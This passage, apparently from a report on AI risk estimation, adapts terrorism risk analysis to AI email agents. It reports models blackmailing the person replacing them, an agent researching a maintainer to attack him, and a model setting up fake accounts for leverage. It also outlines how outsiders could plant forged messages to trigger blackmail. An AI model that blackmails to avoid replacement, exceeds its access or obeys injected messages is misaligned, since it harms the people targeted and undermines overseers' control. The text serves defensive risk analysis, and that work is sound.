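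The defender's estimates of 30% and 60% were correct, but splitting the defences is now better. The probability of attack A could be 0%, 30% or 40%, depending on what the attacker can research, and the defender may have no way to tell which.

Ezell, a risk analyst who had defended the formula, replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011) answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts can't allow for facts that only the terrorists know. The National Research Council found the formula suitable for breaking a risk into parts, but not for calculating the risk of terrorism.

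An AI agent that reads email is vulnerable to the same kind of opponent. In the invented fault tree, a session with unsupervised email has about a 1 in 10 million chance of meeting the other three conditions by accident. An outsider could try to supply all three by sending the agent a forged plan to replace it, evidence of an affair, and a notice that everyone else is unreachable. In 10 million such sessions a year, accidents would produce about one dangerous session. An outsider who succeeded in 1 in 100,000 of them would produce 100.

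The 96% blackmail rate may not apply to those 100 sessions, because an agent may distrust messages from strangers, and developers train models to resist prompt injection. Most criminals would also have simpler uses for a hijacked agent, such as making it forward confidential files. But an outsider who fails can try again with different wording. When situations arise by accident, the failure rate is an average, weighted by how often each message m occurs. Against a well-informed opponent, the highest rate matters:

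- by accident: Σₘ P(m) × P(failure given m)
- under attack: the largest P(failure given m) among the messages the outsider can find

The difference can be enormous, as Angell and colleagues found when they reworded harmful requests.

Publishing test results can also change how often dangerous conditions arise. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker who reads the defender's ranking of five possible attacks and picks the third, assuming that the defender is ready for the top two and that the bottom two are unlikely to work. The attacks at the top of the ranking then never happen. Similarly, a published table of blackmail rates could help an outsider choose which model to target and which story to tell it. This is a reason not to treat the frequency of a published scenario as fixed, though it isn't a strong reason to keep such results secret, since developers and customers need them too.

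### Agents that find their own leverage

Brown and Cox note that conventional risk analysis wasn't developed for systems that can do their own research before deciding what to do. They were writing about terrorists, but the description also fits an AI agent with a search tool. The agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer researched him first, and Claude Mythos 5 created its own means of pressure in the AISI test by setting up fake accounts.

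Suppose that 1 email in 10,000 contains something an agent could use against the person responsible for replacing it. An agent that reads 20 emails in the course of its work has a 0.2% chance of coming across one. If it searches all 20,000 emails in the company's archive, the chance is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^20,000 ≈ 86%

Using the 0.2% figure assumes that the agent reads the same emails whether or not it is threatened. Suppose instead that a threat leads it to search the archive half the time, and that it uses what it finds in 30% of cases. The chance of blackmail after a threat is then 0.5 × 0.86 × 0.3, or about 13%. The 0.2% figure would give 0.002 × 0.3, or 0.06%, which is over 200 times too low.

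The exposure identity still holds if each condition s describes only what is fixed before the agent starts work, such as its tools, its permissions and the contents of the archive. The conditional failure rate then covers everything the agent does after it starts, including searching. To measure that rate, testers would have to give the agent a realistic archive and let it run for a whole session. Anthropic's 2025 scenario instead gave the model the emails about the affair along with the rest of its inbox, so the 96% doesn't account for the chance that an agent won't look for such a secret or won't find it.

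This repair is harder for an agent that carries files or permissions from one session to the next. If it obtains broader access on Monday, it has partly shaped the conditions it starts with on Tuesday. Testers could use a longer unit, such as a month of work, but each trial would require far more resources. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% per month would take about 300 simulated months without a failure.

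### Many copies of one model

So far, this report has counted each session as a separate trial, but millions of sessions may run on the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model responds. Those sessions share any weakness in the weights, much as two pumps can share a manufacturing fault, and a single trigger could reach many of them at once. An attacker could send a forged message to thousands of companies, or a developer could announce that it will retire a model, and every agent that read the news would learn of a threat on the same day.

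The copies wouldn't all respond identically, because each output is partly random, but this randomness does little to prevent a large number of failures. If a trigger reaches 1,000 sessions and each has a 30% chance of failure, between 250 and 350 of them will almost certainly fail.

In one hypothetical case, blackmail attempts happen independently, at an average of one a year. In another, each year has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a trigger that causes 1,000 attempts at once, and otherwise there are no attempts.

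| | Independent attempts | Shared trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of attempts a year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a year with no attempts | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance of ten years with no attempts | 0.005% | 99% |
| Chance of a year with ten or more attempts | about 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |

The average is the same, but a bad year is very different. Police and company lawyers could probably handle two or three cases in a year, whereas a thousand on one day might overwhelm them.

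A record with no attempts is also much less informative about a shared trigger than about independent attempts. Ten years without an attempt would practically rule out independent attempts at an average of one a year, and would put the 95% upper limit at about 0.3 a year. At the same confidence level, those ten years would only show that the chance of a shared trigger is below about 26% a year. If each trigger caused 1,000 attempts, the average could still be up to 260 attempts a year. Lowering the limit on the trigger's chance to 1 in 1,000 a year would take about 3,000 years without an attempt.

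Running more sessions doesn't solve this problem, because n in the 3/n rule is the number of independent trials. If a trigger occurs at most once a year and affects every copy, a billion sessions in a year count as just one trial.

Hydrologists have a similar problem. The National Research Council points out that 50 to 100 years of river measurements can support only a very uncertain estimate of a 1,000-year flood. Hydrologists can extend the record with geological traces of ancient floods and data from similar rivers. AI developers could likewise study incidents at other companies, but their models are too new to have a comparable long-term record.

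Shared weights also allow a developer to correct a known weakness in every copy it runs, whereas a carmaker has to recall cars one by one. This is an advantage only if the developer learns of the first failures before most of the others happen.

### Revised estimates, attacker models and bounds

The National Research Council recommended that Homeland Security look for alternatives to fixed probabilities when modelling intelligent opponents. It suggested models of how attackers and defenders respond to each other, and estimates that analysts update as they observe new conditions and behaviour.

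Updating works best for users' growing trust, because access changes gradually and developers can count some of it. Suppose a developer found unsupervised email access in 10 of 1,000 sessions last year, and finds it in 40 of 1,000 this year. Pooling the samples gives

(10 + 40) / (1,000 + 1,000) = 2.5%

If access really is growing, 4% is closer to the current figure, so the developer should give the older sample less weight. The developer could also calculate the deployment rate for a range of scenarios, from today's access to email access in every session, and check whether its safeguards would be adequate in each one.

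To account for attackers, Cox recommends two-level models, in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses a defence with those responses in mind. An AI developer could approximate this by hiring people to search for the most effective message against each version of its safeguards. The search may miss a more effective message, so the highest failure rate it finds is a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve.

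When the defender can't predict what attackers know, Brown and Cox suggest choosing the option with the smallest maximum expected loss across all the probabilities that seem possible. Suppose accidents would cause 10 blackmail attempts a year, and attackers would cause between 0 and 40, with 2 as the best guess. The developer can adopt only one of two safeguards. Extra training would prevent 90% of the accidental attempts but none of those caused by attackers, while human approval of outgoing email would prevent 60% of both kinds.

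| Safeguard | Attempts if attackers cause 0 | If they cause 2 | If they cause 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra training | 1 | 3 | 41 |
| Approval of outgoing email | 4 | 4.8 | 20 |

Training is better under the best guess, but approval has the smaller maximum. This rule's answer depends on the top of the range, so if 40 is far too high, the developer will have chosen the worse safeguard.

For a trigger that nobody has seen, even a range of probabilities would be guesswork. A developer can still bound the damage by assuming that the trigger will occur and that every session it reaches will fail. With 10 million email-enabled sessions a year, about 1,100 start every hour. If the developer can shut its agents down within an hour of the trigger, the bound is those 1,100 sessions plus any already running. If the shutdown takes a week, the bound is over 190,000. This time is counted from when the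 trigger arrives, because the first report of a problem could come much later.
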